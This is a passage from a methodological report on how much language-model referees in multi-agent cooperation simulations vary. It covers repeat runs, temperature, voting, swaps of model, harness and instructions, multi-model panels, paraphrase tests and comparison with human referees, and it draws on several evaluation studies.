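Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output either. In Yagubyan's study, with ten trials per task, the average minority share at temperature 0 fell to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, and the trials on one task still split evenly. Norman and colleagues ran 17 graders repeatedly at temperature 0, and none was perfectly consistent.

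The likely cause is the way computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order may depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. When two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ. Yagubyan suggests rounding and batching as probable explanations but does not test them separately.

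*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) offers an analogy from models responding to harmful requests rather than refereeing. Four models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each responded to 876 requests using five seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, between 4.9 and 12.0 per cent of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) across the five seeds. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6 to 23.6 per cent.

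Larsen also estimated how many answers from Llama 3.1 8B are needed to match the verdict from a larger set of samples more than 97 per cent of the time. One was enough at temperature 0 and three at a low temperature. At higher temperatures, three answers matched only about 95 per cent of the time, and ten were needed when all the temperatures were pooled. Extra samples rarely differ at temperature 0, so needing only one there is little evidence of how close the model came to the other decision.

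The AI grader that labelled the answers caused some of the changes Larsen counted. It accounts for at least 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5's label changed at temperature 0. Similarly, if one language model writes the event statement in a simulation and another decides whether the statement counts as a success, the measured floor includes variation from both models.

### Which seed to change

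A simulation can use separate seeds for the dice, the agents' starting memories, the players' language models and the referee's language model. To measure the noise floor in a replay, the experimenter keeps the dice seed and changes only the referee's seed. Reusing the referee's seed would test whether the software can reproduce an output, but wouldn't measure how the referee would vary in ordinary use.

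The number of seeds a study reports may therefore be of little use for judging how much a referee's own rulings vary. Epstein's original games used three seeds, but these changed the dice and the scripted run, and each referee ruled on each game only once, so he had no measure of the referees' own variation until he ran the repeats.

In a rerun test, the spread of scores between runs under the same referee replaces the noise floor. In the example with a 60 per cent chance of "caught", the village's score has a standard deviation of about 0.245. With ten independent runs under each referee, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.11, which is larger than the true difference of 0.075. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level would require about 170 runs under each referee.

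An experimenter can check the analysis by running a second batch under the old referee and analysing it as if it were a narrator swap. A correct analysis should report a significant effect only about 5 per cent of the time. If significant effects appear much more often, the experimenter may have treated rulings from the same run as independent, or the provider may have changed the model between batches.

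### Voting over repeated rulings

An experimenter can also ask the referee for several rulings on each action and use the majority. A few rulings greatly reduce the noise when the referee gives the same ruling most of the time. For an action that passes with probability 0.9, a majority vote of three cuts the noise floor from 18 to about 5 per cent. For Ana's trick, with a 60 per cent chance of "caught", even a vote of eleven lowers it only from 48 to 37 per cent.

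Yagubyan found the same pattern in AI graders. A vote of three matched the 50-trial majority about 90 per cent of the time, and a vote of eleven matched it 95 per cent. On the 15 less stable tasks, reaching 90 per cent took a vote of 15, and a vote of 50 wasn't enough for 95 per cent. Because the 50-trial majority came from the same grader, these figures measure how stable a vote is, not whether it is right.

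Haldar and Hockenmaier compared votes with human labels. For SummaC, the table gives each grader's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Grader | Average single run | No sampling | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

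Voting improved all three graders by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. The paper also concludes that turning off sampling hurts performance, but the evidence for this is weaker because the losses against an average single run were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

Voting can't correct an error that the referee makes consistently. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of any grader on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, yet its verdict changed on 18.9 per cent of pairs when the two answers swapped places. A referee that consistently favoured whichever villager spoke first would still do so however many votes the experimenter took. More votes from one model also can't show how a different model would rule.

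Voting may also remove variation that a simulation should have. If an attentive neighbour would catch Ana's trick 60 per cent of the time, a large enough vote makes it nearly certain that she is caught, much as temperature 0 does. When the referee gives odds, as in Epstein's exercise, the experimenter can avoid this by asking for several estimates, averaging them and rolling the die once. Ana then still has a chance of getting away with it, and averaging nine estimates cuts the random variation in the odds to a third if the estimates are independent.

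## Changing the referee's model

Epstein replaced Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro in his replay, using bare API calls for both models. The two referees reached different outcomes on 7.7 per cent of actions under Semi-Rigid and 17.5 per cent under Free. Each model's inconsistency with itself would account for more than half of this disagreement.

| Latitude | Outcomes changed | Mean noise floor | Excess | 95% interval, bootstrap | 95% interval, jackknife |
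|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-Rigid | 7.7% | 4.4% | 3.3 points | 0.5 to 6.1 | −0.2 to 6.8 |
| Free | 17.5% | 14.7% | 2.8 points | −0.5 to 5.9 | −1.2 to 6.8 |

The bootstrap draws nine games at random from the original nine, allowing repeats, and recalculates the excess 10,000 times. The jackknife leaves out one game at a time and estimates the error from how much the result changes. Its intervals are wider and include zero under both latitudes. Epstein warns that the bootstrap intervals are probably too narrow, because resampling nine games can't reproduce variation absent from them.

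In a game of 42 actions, an excess of 3 points is about one and a quarter outcomes, and the games varied by much more than that. Under Semi-Rigid, the swap changed no outcomes in one game and six in two others. Under Free, it changed between two and ten. If further games varied as much as these, an experimenter would need about 17 games under Semi-Rigid and 29 under Free for an 80 per cent chance of detecting excesses of this size. Games from a different scenario would be even more useful, since these nine reuse much of the same text.

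Epstein also tried several reasonable ways of calculating the Opus floor from the agent-session repeats, and the excess stayed between 2.0 and 3.7 points.

### How far apart the two referees may be

The excess averages squared gaps in pass probability, so 3 points (0.03) corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of √0.03, or about 0.17. An excess of this size therefore doesn't mean that the two referees are nearly identical. At the top of the jackknife intervals, 6.8 points, the gap would be 0.26. The data are compatible both with referees that hardly differ and with referees that differ a great deal.

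The referees also differed in how many actions they passed. The rulebook passed 271 of the 378 actions. The table compares Epstein's other referees with the rulebook on the same dice. The last two columns are calculated from his totals.

| Referee | Passes | Outcomes changed from the rulebook | Net change in passes | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
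| Panel of four models | 279 | 40 | +8 | 24 | 16 |
| Free, Opus, agent session | 280 | 47 | +9 | 28 | 19 |
| Free, Opus, bare call | 287 | 38 | +16 | 27 | 11 |
| Free, Gemini, bare call | 251 | 44 | −20 | 12 | 32 |
| Semi-Rigid, Opus, agent session | 258 | 19 | −13 | 3 | 16 |
| Semi-Rigid, Opus, bare call | 265 | 20 | −6 | 7 | 13 |
| Semi-Rigid, Gemini, bare call | 279 | 18 | +8 | 13 | 5 |

The panel changed 40 outcomes, adding 24 passes and removing 16, which raised the pass rate from 71.7 to 73.8 per cent. Someone who saw only those rates might conclude that the referee had made almost no difference, although more than one action in ten had turned out differently.

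Epstein concludes that swapping the adjudicator leaves the exercise about as easy as before and mainly changes which actions succeed. This conclusion fits the panel's results better than those from the swap between Opus and Gemini. When both ruled freely through bare calls, Opus passed 287 actions and Gemini 251, a difference of 9.5 percentage points. They disagreed on 66 actions, and Opus was more generous on 51 of them. If the two were equally severe and their rulings were independent, such an uneven split would be very unlikely. But rulings within a game are not independent, and each total comes from a single run, so a difference in severity is likely but not certain.

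Gemini was more generous than Opus under Semi-Rigid, with 279 passes to 265. It is therefore unsafe to call either model the harsher referee without stating its instructions. An analysis of the odds the two models gave supports this. The choice of model alone accounted for 1.0 per cent of the variance, and its interaction with latitude for 5.6 per cent. Differences between actions accounted for 34.0 per cent, and the design did not explain most of the rest.

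### Why average cooperation is not enough

A cooperation study that reports only an average could miss such changes. Suppose agents make 100 offers of help when they can talk to each other and 100 when they can't. The first referee lets 60 offers succeed when agents can talk and 40 when they can't. A second referee lets 50 succeed in each condition. Average success is 50 per cent under both referees, but the effect of talking is 20 percentage points under the first and zero under the second.

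Even if the totals match in every condition, the successes may go to different agents or come at different times. In the seed-money scene, a village where Ben catches a cheat on the first evening may develop differently from one where he catches her on the last. A study that swaps referees should therefore compare individual rulings and each condition's results, as well as the overall average.

*UserProxyBench* found a similar problem with simulated customers. Their most common fault was to give information before the agent asked for it. This lowered the agent's pass rate by only about 4 points on average. But among successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls when the customer volunteered too much information, so it got the same reward for an easier task.

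### The harness as a rival explanation

An experimenter who changes the model may also change the harness, which is the software that calls the model and sets its system prompt, tools and output limits. An apparent difference between models could then be due to the harness.

Epstein ran Opus in two harnesses, the bare API call and the agent session. They differed in their prompts and tools, and a bare call could return at most 8,192 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), while the session enforced no limit. Switching harness changed 5.0 per cent of outcomes under Semi-Rigid and 14.6 per cent under Free. The figure for Free is not far below the 17.5 per cent from changing the model.

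Neither figure establishes that the harness matters. Separating its effect from noise requires the floor in both harnesses, but Epstein repeated Opus only in the agent session. Under Semi-Rigid, the figure for the harness swap is 2.1 points above that session's floor of 2.9 per cent (95 per cent interval for the difference, −0.9 to 4.8). Under Free, it is 1.3 points below the floor of 15.9 per cent (−5.8 to 3.4). These comparisons understate the effect of the harness if Opus varies less on bare calls than in the agent session, and overstate it if Opus varies more. The Free comparison is even weaker because its bare rulings come from the panel.

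The harness did change how Opus wrote its Free rulings. Its average difficulty was 11.68 in the agent session and 7.42 on bare calls, and its average modifier was 7.24 in the session and 2.72 on bare calls. These increases mostly cancelled out, so the average chance of success was 74.5 per cent in the session and 77.0 per cent on bare calls, a much smaller difference than difficulty alone would suggest.

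A swap can also introduce unnoticed differences in settings. In *UserProxyBench*, GPT-5.4-mini played the customer with high reasoning effort, while Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended thinking because the test software did not pass on the setting. Part of the 15-point range in the agent's reward may therefore come from how the researchers ran the models. A narrator swap needs both referees in the same harness, with comparable settings and a repeat run of each. If the harness may matter too, both models should run in both harnesses.

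### Panels of several models

A study can avoid relying on one model by letting several models rule on each action. Epstein's four-model panel uses the median of its members' implied chances of success, which is the average of the middle two. This use of the median comes from wargaming practice, where it limits the influence of one extreme opinion in a small group.

The panel has to combine the chances, because the difficulty and the modifier have no fixed meaning apart from each other. An invented panel of three shows what goes wrong otherwise:

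| Member | Difficulty | Modifier | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 | +9 | 65% |
| Second | 9 | +1 | 65% |
| Third | 17 | +1 | 25% |
| Medians taken separately | 17 | +1 | 25% |
| Median of the chances | | | 65% |

Two members agree on 65 per cent, but taking the medians of the difficulties and modifiers separately gives the third member's ruling. Epstein's first version of the panel used this method. The two methods differed on 307 of the 378 actions, by about 2 points of difficulty on average and at most 7.

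To see whether one model dominated the panel, Epstein removed each member in turn and took the median of the remaining three. This changed 3.8 per cent of outcomes and moved the chance of success by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The four members had similar influence. By comparison, replacing a single Free referee with the other model moved the chance of success by 20.4 points.

The comparison favours the panel, because removing one of four models is a smaller change than replacing the only one. The other three models' rulings were also reused, so the 3.8 per cent includes no variation between runs. A fairer test would replace one member with a fifth model and also run the original panel twice. Epstein did neither, so we don't know how much the panel's rulings vary between identical runs. The panel was also no closer to the rulebook than Opus alone on bare calls, with 40 changed outcomes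 against 38.

Disagreement among the members was almost unrelated to whether a ruling changed, with a correlation of 0.02, so it is probably a poor guide to which rulings most need checking. Epstein measured disagreement as the gap between the highest and lowest chance of success given by any member, and expected rulings with a wide gap to change more often. Where the gap was under 15 percentage points, 9.1 per cent of outcomes changed, compared with 10.5 per cent where it was over 35 points.

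"Changed" in this test means that the panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's. Panel members can agree that the rulebook is wrong, which gives a narrow gap and a changed outcome. They can also disagree widely about an action that a very high roll settles anyway. The result therefore shows that disagreement predicted departures from the rulebook poorly. Only a repeat run could show whether disagreement predicts which rulings would change between runs.

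The members' stated confidence was no more helpful. They could answer "not sure" if their confidence was below 0.4, but the lowest confidence in their 1,511 individual rulings was 0.56. All four models ran through the same serving route, so a fault there could have affected the whole panel.

### The missing cooperation study

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no cooperation study that changes the game master's model while keeping the players fixed. The searches did not cover the wider web or specialist wargaming literature, so such a study may exist. Without one, there is no direct estimate of how much changing only the referee's model affects a cooperation rate.

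Some related work comes close to this design. *CriticaLLM* (2026) used several language models as game masters for tabletop role-playing, but the players were nine human volunteers and the study did not measure cooperation. Most players reported that the game master often misunderstood the intentions behind their actions, an error that could matter a great deal when an agent tries to help or deceive someone. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-playing models in simulated story worlds, acknowledges that it ran no swap on the environment's side and so can't separate the environment's influence. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) describes a game-world engine tested mainly with one provider's models. The paper reports no effect size for its small pilot because the AI grader varied so much.

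Studies that swap the model behind a simulated user are much more common, though they are only indirect evidence about referees. *Lost in Simulation* is one of the few that also report the variation between runs. It compared four user models, with three runs for each. The agent succeeded on 75.9 per cent of tasks with Sonnet 4.5 as the user, 67.0 per cent with Sonnet 3.7, and at most 71.3 per cent with the other two. The gap of nearly 9 points between the two Sonnet models is about three times the standard error.

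*Rufus-Air* (2026) tested four agents in three customer-service domains with three simulated users. GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0 on retail tasks with Sonnet 4 as the simulated user and 80.7 with Sonnet 5. All four agents did best with Sonnet 5 in every domain, so much of the effect resembles a difference in severity. The order of the agents changed less than their scores did, and in telecom it didn't change at all. But the leading agent's advantage in retail was only 0.2 points with Sonnet 5, so a ranking can stay the same after the simulated user is changed even when the difference between the agents' scores has almost disappeared.

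*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) kept twelve configurations of a Sonnet 4.5 agent fixed and changed the model playing the customer from Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4. The mean reward fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The paper describes GPT-5.4 as the harsher customer, but the agent may instead have benefited from talking to its own model. A comparison with only one agent model can't distinguish these explanations.

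They also ran 25 agents with each customer and report that the ranking held. As evidence, they cite the correlation between an AI grader's ranking and an automatic measure of success, which was 0.94 with one customer and 0.93 with the other. The grader therefore worked about equally well with both customers, but these correlations do not directly compare the agents' order under one customer with their order under the other.

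*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese customer-service benchmark, compared several simulated users and adopted the one that distorted the results least. Researchers running a cooperation study could choose a referee model in a similar way, if they have a standard to measure distortion against.

Agreement among models does not show that they are accurate, because they may share the same bias. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, at rates as high as 77.8 per cent. A researcher who swapped one of these models for another might get stable results that were consistently too high.

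### Models that simulate the environment

A model that simulates the environment does a job closer to a referee's, since it has to predict what an action changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 actions in software environments such as a fund-management system. Each model received the current state, the action and the code that carries it out, and had to predict the message the agent would see and the new state. The researchers ran the real code to get the correct answers.

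The seven models predicted the whole new state correctly for 32.5 to 42.3 per cent of actions. They were right at least 99 per cent of the time when nothing should have changed, but only 10.0 to 23.0 per cent of the time when something should have. The test was strict, because one wrong field made the whole state wrong and some fields, such as timestamps, depended on information the models didn't have. The models also ran without extended reasoning. Liu and colleagues measured how accurately models simulate software, but did not test how replacing one simulator with another would affect an agent's score.

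When four of the models got the state wrong on actions that should have made at least three changes, they still gave exactly the right message in 50 to 64 per cent of cases. In the seed-money scene, the same error would be an event statement that correctly describes Ana dropping six coins into the box while the game master's record still shows her holding ten. The villagers would have no reason to notice, and the mistake would carry over into every later ruling that used the record.

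## Changing the referee's instructions

Whether Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the more generous referee in Epstein's exercise depended on their instructions. An experimenter can test the effect of instructions directly by changing them while keeping the model fixed.

The referee's instructions can be changed in two ways, which answer different questions. The first is to reword them while keeping the referee's job the same. If the cooperation rate then changes, the finding depends on the wording. The second is to change how much the referee can decide, for example by letting it set the odds itself instead of adjusting a figure from the rulebook. Because this changes the referee's job, a different cooperation rate would show that the finding is specific to one design and may not hold under another, but it wouldn't be a sign of a fault.

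### A rewording and a change of latitude

Either of these two instructions could govern the seed-money scene:

> Decide what the attempted action achieves. Use only the facts in the scene. If they leave the result open, choose the more likely result. State it in one sentence and name every villager who saw it happen.

> You will receive a scene and an attempted action. In one sentence, give the action's result and say which villagers witnessed it. Use only the facts of the scene, and if they don't settle the result, pick the more likely one.

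The two versions give the referee the same duties in a different order. If the second ended with "where they do not settle the matter, assume that the attempt succeeds", it would read just as smoothly, but Ana's trick would now succeed whenever the scene left it open whether Ben was looking. That edit changes a rule, so a shift in cooperation after it would not be evidence about the effect of phrasing.

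The next pair changes the latitude from Semi-Rigid to Free:

> The rulebook gives this action a 60 per cent chance of success. You may move that figure by up to 15 percentage points if a fact in the scene justifies it. Name the fact and give the final chance.

> Judge for yourself how likely this action is to succeed. Treat any odds the player has stated as one more claim. Give your reasons and the final chance.

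The first instruction limits the final chance to between 45 and 75 per cent, while the second allows any value, so some rulings will probably differ however well the referee follows them.

Some edits are hard to classify as either a rewording or a new design. For example, asking for the reasons before the result, or for a filled-in form instead of a sentence, doesn't change the rules but may change how the model reaches its answer. The experimenter should decide how to classify such edits before running the experiment.

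### Checking that a paraphrase is equivalent

A paraphrase test is only as good as the claim that the two texts mean the same thing. One way to check that claim is the following:

1. List every duty in the original: what the referee may consider, what it does when the facts run out, how far it may depart from a rule, and what it must report. Confirm that the paraphrase contains each duty and adds none.
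2. Write about twenty short test cases, including several where the facts run out, and ask people who don't know the study's hypothesis to apply one version or the other to them. Readers of the two versions should reach the same rulings about as often as two readers of the same version do.
3. Include a few decoys, such as the version that assumes success. If readers treat a decoy as equivalent, the cases are too easy to detect a real difference.
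4. Fix the list of accepted paraphrases before the referee sees any of them.

Experimenters should not use the referee's rulings to check whether paraphrases are equivalent. If they drop a paraphrase because the referee ruled differently under it, they discard the result the test was meant to find. A language model can help write candidate paraphrases, but its judgment of their equivalence is doubtful because it may react to the same quirks of wording as the referee.

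The test works like a narrator swap, but it changes the wording of the referee's instructions instead of the model. It includes a repeat run of each wording.

### Latitude in Epstein's replay

Epstein traces the choice between rules and judgement in wargaming to the Kriegsspiel of the 1820s, in which umpires resolved moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires had turned to their own judgement because the rules were too slow for real operations.

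His replay measured how the choice affects language-model referees. Each referee received the same kinds of information under Semi-Rigid and Free, so the two latitudes differed only in who set the difficulty. The table shows how each referee's results changed from Semi-Rigid to Free on the same dice. The last two columns are calculated from his pass totals.

| Referee | Outcomes changed | Mean noise floor | Excess (95% interval) | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
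|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, agent session | 13.8% | 9.4% | 4.4 points (1.6 to 7.3) | 37 | 15 |
| Gemini, bare call | 12.7% | 9.8% | 2.9 points (−0.3 to 6.5) | 10 | 38 |
| Opus, bare call | 10.6% | not measured | – | 31 | 9 |

Two rows have a floor, which is the mean of the referee's floors under the two latitudes. In both rows, the floor accounts for more than two-thirds of the changed outcomes, mainly because Free rulings vary so much from run to run. The remainder is clearly above zero for Opus and borderline for Gemini.

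With more latitude, Opus passed 22 more actions, both in the agent session and through bare calls, while Gemini passed 28 fewer. An experimenter who tested only one of these models might therefore draw the wrong general conclusion about whether Free refereeing is lenient or strict. The effects nearly cancel when averaged over the two models, which is why Epstein's analysis of the odds attributes just 0.2 per cent of the variance to latitude on its own. Each total comes from a single run, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

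Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about instructions. Epstein tested only one prompt for each latitude, so any difference between Semi-Rigid and Free may partly reflect how those two prompts were worded. He has not published the prompts, though he offers them on request. The recorded prompt sizes for bare calls also differed between conditions, and he could not identify why, so he can't claim that every bare-call referee received a prompt of the same size.

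### How closely the referee follows a player's claim

Latitude also affected how closely the referee's rulings followed a player's confidence. Epstein measured this as the correlation between the player's stated chance of success and the difficulty the referee set. A value of −1 means that the difficulty falls in exact step as the stated chance rises, and 0 means that the stated chance does not predict the difficulty.

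| Latitude | Gemini, bare call | Opus, bare call | Opus, agent session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-Rigid | −0.93 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| Free | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.41 |

The rulebook scores −1.00 by construction, because it calculates the difficulty from the player's figure. The panel of four models scored +0.09.

This could matter a lot in a cooperation study. Under Epstein's rulebook, a player who claims an 80 per cent chance of success faces a difficulty of 5, and one who claims 60 per cent for the same action faces a difficulty of 9, so overstating the chance by 20 points raises the real chance by 20 points. A referee that follows such a rule closely rewards agents that oversell their plans. If those agents also happen to be the selfish ones, the results may make selfishness look advantageous when much of the advantage came from the referee's instructions.

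Epstein concludes that latitude affects this measure more than the choice of model does. The bare-call results support this: moving from Semi-Rigid to Free weakened the correlation by 0.62 for Gemini and 0.46 for Opus, while swapping the models changed it by 0.33 under Semi-Rigid and 0.17 under Free. But in the agent session, moving from Semi-Rigid to Free weakened Opus's correlation by only 0.24, less than the 0.33 from swapping models under Semi-Rigid. He gives no intervals for any of these correlations, so the ranking of the two effects is tentative.

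The panel's figure isn't directly comparable with the others, so the range from −0.93 to +0.09 mixes two slightly different measurements. For a single referee, the correlation excludes the modifier, through which the player's claim could still influence the odds, whereas the panel's difficulty reflects its members' whole judgement. Epstein treats the correlation as a supporting check and relies mainly on outcomes.

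### Why one instruction can be two treatments

Both models received the same Semi-Rigid instruction, to start from the rules and adjust where the player's argument warranted it. Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty in 92.9 per cent of its rulings and Opus kept it in 16.4 per cent. (Epstein does not state which harness the figure for Opus comes from.)

Part of the reason may be that "where the argument warrants it" sets no threshold. One model may change the rulebook's figure only if it finds a serious flaw in it, while another may change it for any relevant detail. The instruction may also have left open which number to adjust. In Epstein's description of Semi-Rigid, the referee moves the modifier within bounds, so a model that adjusted only the modifier and not the difficulty could have followed the instruction faithfully.

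Models given the same instruction may differ in how much latitude they apply, just as patients prescribed the same dose in a drug trial differ in how much they take. If a cooperation effect disappears when a Semi-Rigid Opus replaces a Semi-Rigid Gemini, the cause could be the models' different assumptions about villagers or a difference in how freely they depart from the rules.

A referee that departs from the rulebook more often doesn't necessarily change more outcomes. Opus edited the difficulty far more often than Gemini, yet each changed about 5 per cent of the rulebook's outcomes under Semi-Rigid, and Opus was more consistent on repeat runs. Many of its edits must have been small, offset by the modifier, or irrelevant to the roll. They hardly changed the average difficulty, which was 9.29 under the rulebook and 9.13 or 9.42 under Opus, depending on the harness.

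A study can reduce the ambiguity by giving the referee a numerical limit, as in the example prompt above, and having code enforce it. For each action, it should also record the chance of success under the rulebook and the chance the referee assigned, then report the average gap between the two to show how much latitude each model used.

### When a persona's format changed cooperation

Epstein's experiment leaves open whether rewording alone can matter. An experiment with player agents suggests that it might. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other earned 0. A fixed table decided every payoff, so there was no language-model referee.

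Both players received a short persona describing a strategic participant who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent and stays competitive. The persona appeared as a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list or a table, with 30 runs for each format. With GPT-5.2, cooperation was 98.2 per cent with the prose version and 23.0 per cent with the bulleted list, a difference of 75.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval 62.0 to 88.3).

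The size of the effect depended heavily on the model and on which two formats the researchers compared. These are the changes in cooperation, in percentage points:

| Change of format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

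In a paper on robustness audits published in May, Ye and colleagues describe the same experiment and report gaps of 76, 77, 36 and 1 points for the four models. DeepSeek's 1 point is the gap between prose and bullets, which is consistent with the 1.3 points in the October paper. The 7.7 points given for DeepSeek in the October summary is the largest gap among all three formats. Neither paper explains the small difference for GPT-5.2, which has a gap of 76 points in May and 75.2 in October.

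The two papers' results match less closely in a second experiment, in which 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a simulated social network. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts at a time instead of five raised their tendency to interact with like-minded agents by 0.030 on a scale from −1 to 1. In October, the same change raised it by 0.001. Making agents active more often had no significant effect in May but a clear effect of 0.068 in October. An estimate of how sensitive a simulation is to such changes may therefore not replicate, and anyone who plans to rely on one should run the comparison twice.

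The versions of the persona also differ in wording, not only in layout. The prose version opens by telling the model that it is a strategic participant and mentions "staying competitive" in passing, whereas the bulleted version makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate command. Ye and colleagues don't report checking whether readers found the versions equivalent. But these differences in wording can't fully explain the results for GPT-5.2, because the table version repeats the bullets' phrases almost word for word and produced about 97 per cent cooperation.

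If the software couldn't read a player's answer after one retry, it recorded a defection, so a format that led to more unreadable answers would make players look less cooperative. This leaves some doubt about the comparison between formats. According to the May paper, the researchers kept the data needed to check this, but neither paper gives the failure rates by format.

### From players' prompts to a referee's

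These experiments changed what the players read about themselves but not the wording of any referee's prompt, so the 75-point drop is not an estimate of the effect of rewording one.

The test is worth running because a referee is also a language model that reads a prompt, and its instructions affect every ruling and so every player. Two other changes that Ye and colleagues made are closer to a referee's work, because they altered how the game was described to the players. Cooperation with GPT-5.2 rose by 19.3 points when the instructions replaced the usual labels with language about cooperating "fairly" or exploiting the other person. It fell by 6.2 points when the history of play appeared as a narrative instead of a table. A referee makes such choices constantly. It can report that Ana kept four coins or that she cheated her neighbours, and the players may respond differently even though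 the ruling is the same.

The effect size for players may not carry over to referees. A persona sets an agent's goals, and the agent reads it again in every round before choosing between two moves. A referee's instructions mostly concern what is likely to happen in the scene, and dice, written rules or the players' other options may limit the effect of a changed ruling. The results for players also ranged from 1 to 78 points across four models for the same change of format, so no single figure would apply even to another player model.

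Interaction between players makes the effect of a rewording even harder to predict. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with a single model playing against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. For GPT-5.2, switching from prose to bullets changed cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against the fixed strategies, compared with 75.2 when two copies of the model played each other. Switching from prose to a table changed it by an average of 58.9 points against the fixed strategies, but only 1.2 between two copies. Some of the contrast may arise because both players' prompts changed when two copies played each other, while only one player's changed against a fixed strategy. Even so, the number of rulings that a rewording flips in a replay may be a poor guide to its effect in a rerun.

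### Graders and the layout of their prompts

AI graders do a job closer to a referee's, since they also read a case and return a verdict. Merely changing the order of two answers in the prompt affected even Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable grader that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench. A referee with a low noise floor should therefore still get the paraphrase test. But swapping two answers is a narrower change than rephrasing an instruction, so the result doesn't show how many rulings would flip if the referee's prompt were reworded.

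Changing how much a grader's instructions specify is closer to changing how much latitude a referee has. Epstein has proposed but not yet run an experiment on this. Graders would mark answers to clinical questions using a rubric at three levels of detail, and some answers would contain good behaviour that the rubric doesn't mention, such as an honest refusal. He expects graders with more detailed rubrics to agree more often but miss more of that behaviour. Similarly, a referee with tight instructions might rule consistently but always reject a sensible act of cooperation that the rules didn't anticipate.

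### How many wordings to test

Two prompt variants are too few to test whether a referee is sensitive to format. If Ye and colleagues had compared only prose with a table, GPT-5.2 would have looked almost unaffected by format, with a gap of 1.2 points, but the third version revealed its sensitivity. They make the general point in the May paper that two prompt variants are weaker evidence than several reasonable ones.

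A rough calculation shows how many more may be necessary. If a share s of all reasonable wordings would overturn a finding, the chance that k wordings drawn at random all miss it is:

(1 − s)ᵏ

If one wording in five would overturn the finding, a test of two wordings will miss the problem 64 per cent of the time and a test of ten will miss it 11 per cent of the time. Fourteen wordings bring the risk below 5 per cent. If only one wording in ten would overturn the finding, getting below 5 per cent takes 29. The formula assumes enough runs per wording to recognise a reversal, which may be expensive. A study with a budget for only five wordings can still report the results, as long as it doesn't claim to have ruled out a rare wording that would overturn the finding.

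With a fixed number of runs, testing more wordings usually gives a better estimate of average cooperation than running each wording more times. Suppose the village's average score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.10, and between runs of the same wording with a standard deviation of 0.245, as in the earlier example. With 300 runs in total, three wordings give a standard error of about 0.059, ten give 0.035 and thirty give 0.023.

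Testing more wordings also makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance. If ten wordings have exactly the same effect and each gets 30 runs, the highest and lowest average scores will typically differ by about 0.14, so the largest gap is a poor headline figure. A study should report the result for every wording and estimate the real variation between them by subtracting the variance expected from run-to-run noise.

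The wordings should be chosen before anyone sees the results, because a researcher who wants a robust finding can keep the paraphrases that agree with it, and a critic can keep writing new ones until one contradicts it. For their audit procedure, Ye and colleagues recommend that, before seeing any results, researchers record the baseline, the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and how much change the claim can tolerate. To test a language-model referee, the experimenter could have someone outside the project write forty candidate paraphrases, apply the equivalence check, draw ten at random from those that pass, and publish the list with a date. The original prompt should stay in the comparison, because the published finding came from it. If a paraphrase later turns out to be faulty, the report should give the results with and without it.

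The same set of wordings improves a test of latitude. With five versions of the Semi-Rigid instruction and five of the Free one, an experimenter can see whether results differ more between the two groups than within each group. Epstein used a single prompt for each latitude, so a difference in results could come from either the latitude or the wording.

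## Comparing the referee with human referees

An experimenter can measure how much the rulings vary by repeating the runs, swapping the model and rewording the instructions. To learn whether a competent person would have made the same rulings, the experimenter has to ask people to rule on the same actions.

### Designing an agreement study

People and models may agree almost perfectly on one type of ruling and hardly at all on another, so the experimenter should first sort the logged rulings by type. In the seed-money scene, the types might be what happens to the coins, whether Ben notices the ones in Ana's hand, who hears his accusation, and whether Ana can talk her way out of it. A simple random sample would be mostly routine actions. If one action in twenty is a trick, 100 random rulings will include only about five tricks. The experimenter should instead draw a set number of rulings of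 each type, report agreement separately for each, and weight the types by their real frequency in any overall figure.

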